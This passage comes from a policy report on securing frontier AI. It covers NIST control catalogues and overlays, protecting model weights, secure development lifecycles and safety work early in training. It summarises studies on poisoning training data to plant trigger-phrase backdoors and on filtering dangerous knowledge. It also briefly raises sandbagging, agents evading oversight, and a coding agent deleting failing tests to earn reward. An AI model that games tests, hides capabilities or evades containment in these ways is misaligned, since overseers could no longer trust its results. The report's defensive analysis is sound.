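The layout is useful because one outcome can lead to quite different work. A company that thought only about protecting its model might forget that attackers could also exploit its new security tool's permissions. But the priorities are meant for organisations of every kind, so a level that suits a retailer with a customer-service chatbot may be too low for a company whose model weights a foreign intelligence service wants.

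The profile's coverage of catastrophic risk is narrow. Secure covers theft and tampering. Thwart covers AI-enabled cyberattacks from the potential victim's perspective. A hospital could use it to prepare for more convincing phishing emails, but it gives a developer little help in deciding whether to release a model that can write them. The profile does not cover biological misuse, and it covers loss of control only where an agent's behaviour creates a cybersecurity problem.

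The Cyber AI Profile is also still a preliminary draft. According to NIST (2025), more than 6,500 people had joined the group contributing to it by December 2025, and a fuller public draft was planned for 2026. After a workshop in January and three online sessions in April and May, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the project's new name, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants raised the need for consistent terms and asked how stable the profile would be over time. As Mondaq notes, the draft does not define AI, which keeps it flexible but does not help make its terms consistent.

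### A control applied to model weights

Profiles show a developer where to concentrate, but an outcome such as "access permissions follow the principle of least privilege" still leaves many details unspecified. NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, is more detailed. It sorts its controls into 20 "families", such as access control, incident response, and awareness and training. Many controls come with "enhancements", which strengthen them, and with blanks that the organisation fills in, such as how often it runs a check.

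The table shows how a developer might apply the least-privilege control (AC-6), two of its enhancements, and two related ones to model weights.

| Control | A possible application to model weights | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6: least privilege | Only named staff and programs can read the weights | The list of accounts, with a reason for each |
| AC-6(7): review of privileges | A manager goes through the list every 30 days | Dated reviews and the accounts removed |
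| AC-6(9): logging of privileged functions | Every export of the weights leaves a record | Whether the records match the approved exports |
| AC-3(2): dual authorisation | Two people approve each export | The approvals for a sample of exports |
| SC-7(10): prevention of exfiltration | The network limits and monitors outgoing data | The result of an attempt to smuggle out a dummy file |

The third column makes a catalogue valuable because it gives outside assessors something specific to check. They can compare a list of accounts with a list of jobs in an afternoon, but they can't do much with a statement that a developer "manages access".

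SC-7(10) is an interesting case because weights are large. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the network allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave from the machines that hold them, a thief needs

1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days

to get them all out, which gives the defenders time to notice. The limit is harder to set on machines that answer customers' questions, because they have to send out a lot of data anyway.

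Even when developers apply AC-6 carefully, the program that runs the model must be able to read the weights, so an attacker who takes over that program gains the same access. AC-6 also does not stop someone from imitating a model by collecting its answers to a very large number of questions, because this does not require access to the weights. Developers need other controls for both problems, which is another reason to use a catalogue rather than a few good rules.

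### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through "overlays". An overlay selects the relevant controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. NIST (2026) planned five volumes in an outline it issued in January:

1. an overview and methodology
2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI
3. adapting and using generative AI
4. security controls for AI developers
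5. using AI agents, alone or in groups

The outline includes draft text for 11 controls and names nearly 50 others for possible inclusion. NIST extends AC-6, the least-privilege control, to "models, and pipelines" as well as people. It advises organisations to consider giving separate identities to the systems that train, run and monitor a model, and to restrict each one to particular data, files and computers. If all three systems share an account, an attacker who breaks into the least important one can reach everything the account can, and the logs won't show which system the attacker used.

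Most of the changes are minor, however. NIST does not alter the control's requirement in any of the 11 examples. It adds explanatory discussion to each and, for vulnerability scanning, also suggests when to scan. An assessor would therefore hold an AI system to much the same requirements as any other software. That is reasonable for the ordinary computer systems around a model, but it means the model's own behaviour is addressed mostly in the discussion text.

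The example for SA-15(1), on quality metrics, comes close to a release rule, because NIST does not expect anyone to deploy a model that fails the organisation's own metrics. A frontier developer could include dangerous capabilities among those metrics. But the organisation still sets the pass mark, so the control catalogue, though more exact than the AI RMF, has the same problem as the AI RMF does in letting organisations set their own risk tolerance.

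Two of the assumptions in the outline would need to change before it suited frontier developers.

NIST assumes that the AI systems in question are of "moderate" impact and that the organisation already has the corresponding baseline of controls. In the federal scheme that NIST uses, a system is moderate impact if a security failure could have a serious adverse effect, and "high" impact if the effect could be severe or catastrophic. The assumption therefore excludes the cases that concern people most about frontier AI. NIST asked for comments on it and intends to revisit it.

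The other assumption appears under SC-7(10), where NIST suggests that data theft may have less impact during development and training than after deployment. That could well be true of its two examples, software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants, but it is often wrong for a frontier developer. The weights can be worth stealing well before release, when they may not yet have the safeguards that the developer adds before the public gets access.

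The volume for AI developers matters most for frontier AI, and it could resolve both problems. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would link SP 800-53 to NIST's secure software guidance for AI and to its draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1). The link to AI 800-1 is promising because it could extend the catalogue beyond theft and tampering to cover what people do with a model. NIST described the work as "resources pending".

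The schedule has slipped. NIST originally hoped to issue a draft of its first overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter (April to June 2026). On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page announced a new name for the project, but the newest overlay text on the page was still the January outline. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. That date now looks optimistic, since the developers' volume is fourth in line.

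### Which attacker should the weights withstand?

Two developers can both apply AC-6 when one could stop only a bored teenager and the other could stop a foreign intelligence service. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, proposed a scale that captures this difference in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and steal weights, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

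- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** the routine operations of leading state hacking groups
- **SL5:** the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

SP 800-53 leaves each organisation to decide how much security is enough, and the levels help with that decision. They also make it harder for a company to present a long list of controls as proof of good security. A company with no protection against a dishonest engineer hasn't reached SL3, however many controls it has.

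But the scale doesn't determine which level of security a model needs. Someone still has to decide whether a model that can help a novice with a biological weapon belongs at SL3 or SL5. Nevo and colleagues thought that SL5, which protects against the most capable attackers, would take much more investment over several years. A developer that committed to SL5 before training its next model might have to wait a long time while competitors went ahead.

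Some of the stricter controls could come from NIST SP 800-172, which Ee and colleagues pointed to. It contains additional requirements for organisations facing sophisticated state attackers. These aim to make a system hard to penetrate, limit the damage when someone does get in, and keep the system working through an attack. Limiting the damage is especially relevant to model weights. A developer that assumes an intruder is already on its network would split up access to the weights and search for signs of theft.

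In 2026 NIST also released a draft on data centre security, SP 800-239. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes it as an analysis of threats and security gaps in the computing infrastructure for training and running AI, with basic recommendations. Comments were open until 25 September. The draft divides responsibility between data centre operators, their tenants and model owners, but focuses more on the operators. This helps against theft of model weights through physical or network access, but less against an engineer at the AI company who already has permission to read the files.

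The draft is voluntary for private companies. Mondaq points out that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became requirements in federal contracts. A catalogue for frontier AI might likewise become binding, without a new law, on any developer that wants to sell to the government. The choice between a moderate and a high baseline therefore matters more than it would in a purely advisory document.

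### Lessons from the financial sector

The Financial Services AI RMF adapts NIST's framework to the financial industry and contains 230 controls, about three for every outcome in the AI RMF. An industry can therefore write a catalogue of controls from the framework's general language without waiting for NIST to finish its overlays.

Frontier developers would find it harder to write such controls than financial firms, which have worked for decades with regulators who examine their records. Many of the financial firms' AI risks, such as unfair lending decisions or undetected fraud, resemble problems they already had, and they can see when a control fails because customers complain and money goes missing. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that helps to cause an epidemic, and the harm would be too great to learn by letting controls fail. The financial catalogue is good evidence that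 industries can write controls for familiar harms in a new technology, but weak evidence that they could do so for unfamiliar ones.

Ee and colleagues preferred that NIST write a frontier catalogue, with an industry body as the alternative. An industry body would probably be faster, since most people who know how frontier models work are employed by the companies concerned. But those companies could then decide how demanding the controls are. As a compromise, an industry body could write the first version and NIST could set the minimum values in it, such as how long a safeguard must withstand expert attackers.

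### Frontier activities without an agreed control

Frontier developers can already find detailed controls for much of their ordinary security work, including accounts, logs, suppliers and network traffic, but they can find at most guidance for activities specific to frontier AI.

| Activity | Closest material | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a limit on catastrophic risk | Map 1.5, with guidance from Barrett and colleagues | The limit itself, and whether anyone outside the company should set it |
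| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Measure 1.1 | How hard testers must try, and how they rule out sandbagging |
| Deciding whether to train or release | Manage 1.1; SA-15(1) in the overlay outline | The pass mark, and who can stop the company |
| Preventing misuse by customers | AI 600-1; draft AI 800-1 | How much determined effort the safeguards must withstand |
| Protecting weights from states | RAND's levels; SP 800-172; draft SP 800-239 | Which models need which level |
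| Containing an agent that evades oversight | Berkeley's profile for agents | What test would show that the containment holds |

Some progress on containment came in October 2026 with ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that they include strict limits on network access and restrictions on an agent's ability to copy model weights. These are specific enough to become controls, though adopting them is voluntary.

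Lack of resources explains part of the delay, but the remaining gaps also have a scientific cause. An assessor can verify AC-6 because everyone agrees on what excessive access looks like. There is no such agreement on what would show that a model isn't hiding a capability, so a control on sandbagging could only require a developer to run certain tests, and a model might pass them all while still hiding something. For such activities, a catalogue written now would have to specify how much effort a developer must make, such as the number of expert hours spent trying to draw out a dangerous skill, and the figure would need revising as testers learn more. NIST or the Frontier Model Forum could write controls on access to weights without that research, using existing material, and an obvious first step would be to move the developers' overlay to the front of NIST's queue.

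## How would a secure development lifecycle apply to a frontier model?

Software companies have used secure development lifecycles for more than twenty years. Frontier developers can reuse many of the practices for protecting computers, code and access, but the testing stages work less well for a trained model.

### Three models from software

Microsoft created the best-known early example, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). According to Ee and colleagues, it began in the early 2000s as a set of mandatory practices for the company's own teams. It has five core phases, and Microsoft requires checks and approvals in each. In the 2010 version, a team's work looked roughly like this:

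| Phase | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Sets security requirements and decides how serious a bug must be to block the release |
| Design | Works out how someone could attack the product and reduces the ways in |
| Implementation | Uses approved tools, avoids unsafe functions and scans the code with static analysis |
| Verification | Runs the program and feeds it malformed input to see whether it breaks |
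| Release | Prepares for incidents, carries out a final security review and archives the release |

Security training comes before these phases, and incident response comes after them. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* reports that outsiders found vulnerabilities at a much lower rate in software built this way, though Microsoft was evaluating its own process.

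The SDL was designed for teams that finish one phase before starting the next. That approach still suits aircraft software, but most companies now release small changes continuously. DevSecOps, which became popular in the early 2010s, therefore arranges the work as a loop: plan, write, build, test, release, operate, and monitor. Microsoft has moved in the same direction with its "continuous SDL" (Microsoft, 2024).

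Automation makes the loop practical. When a programmer changes a login page, automated tools can scan the code within minutes for known kinds of mistake, check the outside components it relies on, look for passwords left in it and run the product's tests. If a check fails, the tools block the change. People still have to think about how an attacker would behave and decide what to do about unusual results. Ee and colleagues found no definitive version of DevSecOps in 2023, so we can't tell which checks a company runs from its claim to practise it.

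NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a set of practices that a company can add to any lifecycle, whether linear or iterative. The practices fall into four groups: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities. A draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), adds practices for improving the process over time and for delivering reliable updates.

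The supplement for AI is SP 800-218A. In it, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, add six tasks to the framework's existing 42:

- monitor the development environment for suspicious activity
- protect training and testing data from theft and tampering
- protect the model's weights in the same way
- check data for poisoning, bias and tampering before using it
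- record where data came from, and which data have no known origin
- include examples of attacks in the training and testing data

Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to a model's weights, and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access. They also recommend strengthening protections in proportion to the risk, such as by requiring several people to authorise access or keeping the weights on machines with no outside connection.

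SP 800-218A covers only cybersecurity, and its scope ends before deployment and operation. A frontier AI developer could therefore follow it closely and still have no plan for a customer who uses the model to design a weapon.

### One model through six phases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up a general lifecycle for AI, and NIST included it in the AI RMF. The lifecycle has six phases: plan and design; collect and process data; build and use the model; verify and validate; deploy and use; and operate and monitor.

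Ee and colleagues kept the order of the phases but adapted three of them to frontier models. Training includes "alignment", which is further training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Evaluation includes fixing the problems that testers find. Deployment happens in stages, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for a developer to test them all beforehand.

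The table below follows an invented general-purpose model that its developer also plans to sell as a coding agent.

| Phase | Threat | Safety and security work | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | The model turns out to be good at breaking into computers | Forecast its abilities, set limits and have outsiders review the plan | A dated list of requirements | Whether to pay for the training run |
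| Data | Someone plants poisoned text on public websites | Look for tampering and filter out dangerous material | A record of sources and of what the filters removed | Whether the data are fit to use |
| Train and align | An insider copies the weights | Restrict access and train the model to refuse harmful requests | Access logs, and test results for each saved version | Continue, pause or return to an earlier version |
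| Evaluate and mitigate | A determined user gets past the safeguards | Attack the model, fix what fails and test again | A report of the failures that remain | Whether to start releasing it |
| Staged deployment | The agent damages files in a rare situation that testers missed | Give access to trusted users first | Failure counts from real work | Widen access, wait or withdraw |
| Operate and monitor | Criminals find a new way around the safeguards | Watch for misuse and investigate reports | Incident records | Restrict access, retrain or shut down |

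The first row affects most of the others. If the developer writes down an acceptable level of hacking ability before training, the evaluation team has a limit to compare its results with. Executives can still raise the limit, but the dated document makes it harder to do so quietly.

Records from the data phase can become useful years later. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends recording at least each item's source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers later report that attackers controlled a website for one week, the developer can check whether it copied pages from the site that week. Without the records, it might have to either ignore the report or retrain the model.

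A private trial can reveal failures that testers missed, but only if it is large enough. Suppose the coding agent wrongly deletes files once in every 10,000 tasks. Fifty users who each give it 10 tasks a day for two weeks will complete 7,000 tasks. The chance that they see at least one deletion is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^7,000 ≈ 0.50.

So the developer has only an even chance of noticing. The same trial with 500 users covers 70,000 tasks and raises the chance to about 99.9%. The larger trial also exposes more people to the failure, so it makes sense to begin with users who keep good backups.

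Ee and colleagues recommend that developers prepare "deployment corrections" for use after release. These include blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature, forbidding some uses and shutting the model down. Having several options matters because a developer that can only shut the model down will probably hesitate to do so.

### How development departs from the six phases

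A developer may train the same model further many times, including after release, to improve its skills or correct its behaviour, although the table gives the impression of one training phase and one evaluation phase. Each round of training can invalidate some earlier test results.

Small declines can also add up. A developer might accept an update as long as the model's refusal rate on dangerous requests falls by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. If the rate starts at 99%, ten updates could each pass this check and together reduce it to 94%. The model would then comply with 6% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. The developer can catch this by comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

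NIST's advice on retesting is stricter than ETSI's. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the developer retrains a model or adds a new source of data. ETSI requires developers to security-test the models they release, but it only recommends treating "major" updates as new versions that need a fresh evaluation, and it doesn't define "major". A developer could reasonably describe each of the ten updates above as minor.

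Reinforcement learning with tools also mixes up the phases. A model attempts tasks, perhaps by running programs or searching the web, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Because the model generates much of its own training material, the developer has to check the tasks and the scoring as well as any dataset prepared beforehand.

A coding agent might earn full marks by deleting the tests that its program fails. Training would then reward cheating, even if nobody had poisoned the data and every file passed an integrity check. In SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues recommend protecting "reward models", which score another model's answers, and storing them separately from the model in training. That makes the scores harder to tamper with, but it won't correct a badly designed score.

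A model with tools can also affect outside systems before anyone has finished evaluating it. Ee and colleagues included a secure computing cluster in the training phase, mainly to prevent theft or misuse of the weights. The developer now also needs to control what leaves the cluster. The 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is partly for companies that are still training and testing their agents.

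The developer's own staff may use a model for a long time before customers do, but the six-phase scheme has no separate phase for internal use. The public has no access during this period, as in testing, but staff rely on the model for real work and may give it access to valuable systems, as users do after deployment. A developer should probably treat the first internal use as a deployment, with its own decision and limits on access.

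ETSI's definitions support that approach. A company that creates a model and deploys it within its own organisation is both a "Developer" and a "System Operator". As a System Operator, it must test the system before deploying it and log what the system and its users do. The standard isn't designed for academics who build systems only for research, but that exclusion wouldn't cover a company whose engineers use a model every day.

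Those engineers may use it to write the software for the next model. SP 800-218A makes no distinction between code from people and code from AI, because Booth and colleagues assume that developers check all source code before using it. That assumption is sensible but gets harder to satisfy as the amount of code grows. A developer might then use an AI model to review the code too, which brings back the problem of shared blind spots. One high-priority task in SP 800-218A calls for a design review by a qualified person who didn't work on the design, in addition to automated checks.

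The lifecycles of successive models therefore overlap. A model in its last phase may be filtering data or writing training code for a newer model in its first three phases. If the developer later finds a hidden fault in the older model, it will want to know which parts of the newer one to re-examine. A simple precaution, based on the data records in SP 800-218A, is to record which model did which work.

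Open weights cause the most serious difficulty for the last two phases. Once a developer releases the weights publicly, it can't recall them. It can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one or train it further to remove its refusals. The deployment corrections described above don't work on copies that other people are running. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers apply less well to systems with open-source models.

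The developer can still release such a model in stages, first offering access through its own servers and later publishing the weights. But the first stage provides limited evidence, because users of the hosted version can't modify the weights. Before publishing them, the developer would need to test versions that skilled people have deliberately trained to be harmful. It would also need a stricter limit than for a hosted model, since it can't correct a mistake after publication.

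### Code-based tools and learned behaviour

Software lifecycles depend on tools that let a team find a fault, see what changed and confirm a repair. These tools have only rough equivalents for what a model has learned.

| Tool | What it gives a programmer | Nearest equivalent for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The faulty lines, without running the program | Research methods for interpreting a model's internal workings, which give only a partial picture |
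| Comparison of versions | The exact lines that changed | A list of changed numbers that doesn't explain the change in behaviour |
| Unit test | A pass or fail for one small part | A success rate on a sample of tasks |

Confirming that a fix worked is especially hard. If a model gives dangerous advice when a request is written as a poem, the developer can train the model on similar requests, but then has to check whether the fix also works for songs and whether the model has started refusing harmless poems.

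SP 800-218A (Booth et al.) recommends scanning every AI model for malware, backdoors and other vulnerabilities, but acknowledges that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. A scanner can find a malicious program hidden in a model's file. Detecting a model that behaves normally until it receives a secret phrase is much harder, because that behaviour is spread through the weights and doesn't look like a program.

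Test results also need more interpretation. Suppose an old version of a model fails 10 of 1,000 safety tests and a new version fails 17. Because the model's answers vary, chance alone could produce a gap that large fairly often, whereas in ordinary software a programmer would normally treat seven new failures as seven new faults. Automatically blocking every update that fails more tests would stop many harmless ones, but ignoring the increase could let a real decline in safety through. The developer therefore has to run more tests or have someone examine the failures, and both take time.

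The developer also can't fully trace a model's origins. Booth and colleagues point out that ordinary version control works for the code that defines a model's architecture, but the final weights exist only after training, and developers have trouble tracking everything that went into them. They advise developers to follow secure practices as far as possible and document what those practices don't cover. A list of these gaps would help an outside reviewer more than a general claim that the whole model went through a secure lifecycle.

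When a repair fails, the developer may want to return to an earlier version. SP 800-218A recommends criteria for when to stop using a model and when to go back, and gives high priority to planning such responses. It gives low priority to archiving the files from each release, even though a developer can't restore a version it hasn't kept. Archiving should also be a high priority for a frontier model, which may take months and a great deal of money to rebuild. The archived weights need the same protection as the current ones.

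### Is there now an agreed frontier lifecycle?

Ee and colleagues' third recommendation was to develop a detailed lifecycle for frontier AI and link it to the AI RMF where possible. Later guidance provides many parts of such a lifecycle.

SP 800-218A links most of its tasks to AI RMF subcategories; for example, checking data for poisoning corresponds to Measure 2.1 and to Manage 1.2 and 1.3. But it uses a general software lifecycle and encourages organisations to adapt the guidance to whatever machine-learning lifecycle they already have. That makes the guidance easy to adopt, but it doesn't settle which lifecycle phases frontier developers should have in common.

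The ETSI standard is more definite. It grew out of a voluntary code, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and, as Wired-Gov reports, guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It has 13 principles in five phases:

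- **Secure design** (4 principles): training staff, designing for security, assessing threats and keeping people responsible
- **Secure development** (5): protecting assets, infrastructure and suppliers, documenting the work and testing it
- **Secure deployment** (1): informing and supporting users
- **Secure maintenance** (2): issuing updates and monitoring behaviour
- **Secure end of life** (1): disposing of data and models safely

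The last phase, retirement, is a useful addition to the six from Ee and colleagues, who don't discuss it separately. A retired frontier model can still be dangerous if stolen, so a developer has to decide whether to delete the weights or keep guarding them. Deletion conflicts with the need for an archive, and a sensible compromise might be to keep a few old versions under strict control.

ETSI also uses firmer language than NIST. Many provisions in its standard contain the word "shall", and a companion document covers how to assess conformance. However, the standard is a baseline for AI systems in general and covers only cybersecurity, so it contains no test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

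The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to that kind of risk. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for providers of models with "systemic risk", EU law's category for the most capable models. Signatories accept that evaluations are integral to a model's entire lifecycle and that they need to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. They also commit to deciding whether the risks allow them to proceed with development, not just with release or use.

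The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the sequence as lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. Trigger points suit frontier development better than fixed phases do. A developer could set them for a large increase in computing power, for giving a model internet access, and for its first use by staff. They would apply however many times the developer repeated the training. But if the earlier triggers led only to light tests, the fullest assessment could still come after months of internal use.

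| Guidance | How it organises the work | Main gap for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Four groups of practices for any lifecycle | Misuse, and work after deployment |
| ETSI | Five phases | Harms other than cybersecurity |
| EU Code of Practice | Commitments that apply throughout a model's life | A shared list of tasks for each phase |

These documents do not establish an agreed lifecycle for frontier models. They divide the work differently and cover different harms, so two developers could draw on all three and still disagree about when evaluation begins or whether internal use counts as deployment. A frontier developer can still build a fairly complete plan now by taking security tasks from NIST and ETSI and the timing of risk decisions from the EU Code. A common lifecycle would mainly help outsiders compare developers, and it would need shared trigger points more than shared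 phase names.

### Governance and insider security

The main objection to lifecycles, as Ee and colleagues acknowledge, is that they can miss work that runs through every phase. If a company gives each phase to a different team, every team can finish its own tasks while nobody looks after the company as a whole.

An engineer might receive access to the weights during training, then move to the evaluation team and later to customer support. The training team might assume that her new manager will review her permissions, while the new manager might only check that she has the access she needs, not whether she has kept access she no longer needs. She could then still copy the weights when the model is on sale, even though every team completed the steps on its own list.

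Software lifecycles already include some work that isn't tied to a single phase. Microsoft's SDL kept training and incident response outside its five core phases, and the SSDF begins with preparing the organisation, which includes defining roles, training staff and getting a commitment from senior managers. A frontier developer could easily copy these arrangements by adding a few permanent jobs that continue through all six phases, such as reviewing access to weights, and giving each job one owner who stays responsible when the model passes to another team.

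A developer that relied only on published lifecycles could overlook important measures. ETSI, for example, requires staff training and restricted access but has no provision on vetting the people who receive that access. Personnel controls are easier to find in a functional catalogue such as SP 800-53, which has a family of them.

Adding steps to a lifecycle diagram is easier than giving someone the authority to stop work. An evaluation team may have a clear procedure and good evidence that a model has crossed a limit, but it may have little power to delay the release if it reports to the executive responsible for the launch date. Before the first phase begins, the developer has to give one person or committee the power to stop work in any phase.

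## Does it help to do safety work earlier in development?

Ee and colleagues gave four reasons to "shift left", or do safety work earlier in development. Problems should be cheaper to fix before other components depend on them. Some attacks, such as poisoning the training data, happen early. Early work can also remove the causes of recurring mistakes, such as poor testing tools. Finally, it reduces friction between teams. For example, logs for security alerts are easier to design at the start than to add to finished code.

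They also noticed that most AI safety proposals in 2023 focused on testing models late in development and fixing the problems that turned up. They expected this to get harder as models became more powerful and complex.

The first of the four reasons is the best known. People often support it with impressive numbers, but most of those numbers are old or poorly sourced.

### Where the repair-cost figures come from

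In one popular version, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. People often credit these ratios to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In an online note, *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the evidence for claims about software, traced the citation to course notes from 1981 and found that the institute was a corporate training programme, not a research body. Any project data behind the ratios, if they existed, date from 1981 or earlier.

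Other figures have a better source but are about as old. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm or to his related work. The book used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. Later authors often repeated the claim without adding data. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine studies of the effect, but only Boehm's contained real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

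Boehm's own claim was more qualified than many later versions. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), he and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times more than fixing it during requirements and design, but closer to 5 times more in small, non-critical systems.

### A test on 171 projects

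Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and design software. Developers timed their work and recorded when each defect arose and when they removed it. The researchers then divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it removed, so a two-hour review that removed six defects would count as 20 minutes per defect.

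The median times, in minutes per defect, barely rose for mistakes in design and code:

| Where the defect arose | Removed in the first review of that work | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 13 |

Even the rise for requirements was too small, given how much the times varied, to be statistically significant. The only significant difference was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing, a threefold increase and far less than a hundredfold one.

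The study's data stop at delivery, so it can't directly test the claim about repairs after release, although the older studies reported steep rises before delivery too. Menzies and colleagues didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. Most of the projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days.

The study's biggest limitation is that every team used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning and early reviews. The teams were already catching many defects early, removing 44% before coding began, so the results don't show what happens to teams that skip early reviews. Two of the four researchers also worked for the institute that promotes the method.

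However, *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found higher removal costs in later phases of testing. Testing is expensive partly because a failed test shows that something is wrong but not where, so somebody has to find the fault before fixing it. *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), from the software newsletter Computer Things, tentatively concludes that most bugs are fairly cheap to fix, but that a few are expensive and these tend to be design faults. In one analysis, the bugs that took six days or more included unexpected interactions between features and poor performance across the whole system.

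That compromise seems about right for ordinary software. It supports putting effort into early design decisions, but not assuming that every late repair costs 100 times as much. The case for early safety work on AI models needs different evidence, mainly about whether developers can make some repairs late at all.

### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Developers struggle to make a trained model forget dangerous material. They can train it to refuse requests for it, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can often undo that training. The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data, as Ee and colleagues suggested for research on creating or enhancing pathogens.

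In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier safety work helps by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they used relatively harmless knowledge from neighbouring areas of biology as a proxy.

Their filter first flagged documents containing several terms from a list, which made up about 8% of the main training documents. The stricter version removed all of them. In the other version, during the last part of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

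The filtered models did about as well as chance on one form of the proxy test and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge outside biology. A model could get 46% on the original four-option test just by choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version without options.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models largely resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, over ten times more than the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Still, the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, the chips used for training. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could easily train for longer, and they suspect that good training material would be harder to get than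 computing power.

Filtering failed when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use it much as an unfiltered model would. A second safeguard, "circuit breaking", which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, helped with this. But no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. A model that can search the web may therefore regain much of what the filter removed, at least where the information is easy to find.

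Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They describe the model only as "medium" in size. Its accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They call this a 33% reduction, because

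(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The model's advantage over guessing was small to begin with, and two-thirds of it remained. Scores on general knowledge, science, prose and code didn't drop significantly. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore the lost knowledge.

The filtering classifier that scored best on artificial test documents did worse in practice. Adding it as a second check left the trained model with slightly more knowledge about weapons than no filtering did. A developer therefore can't safely judge a filter by its score on sample documents, and has to train a model on the filtered data and measure the model's knowledge.

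Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) included a filter for harmful and toxic text in a wider scheme for building in safety from the start. O'Brien and colleagues found that its models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular facts. If they are right, filtering would also do little to prevent hacking skills that develop from general programming ability.

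### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Attackers can also poison training data to create a "backdoor", which makes a model misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant far more.

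Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger models did not take more poisoned documents to backdoor. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

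For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 420,000 of about 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. A developer that checked whether its data were "99.9% clean" would learn almost nothing about this risk.

Random spot checks wouldn't help much either. Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 10,000 at random. The chance that they see even one poisoned document is

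1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%.

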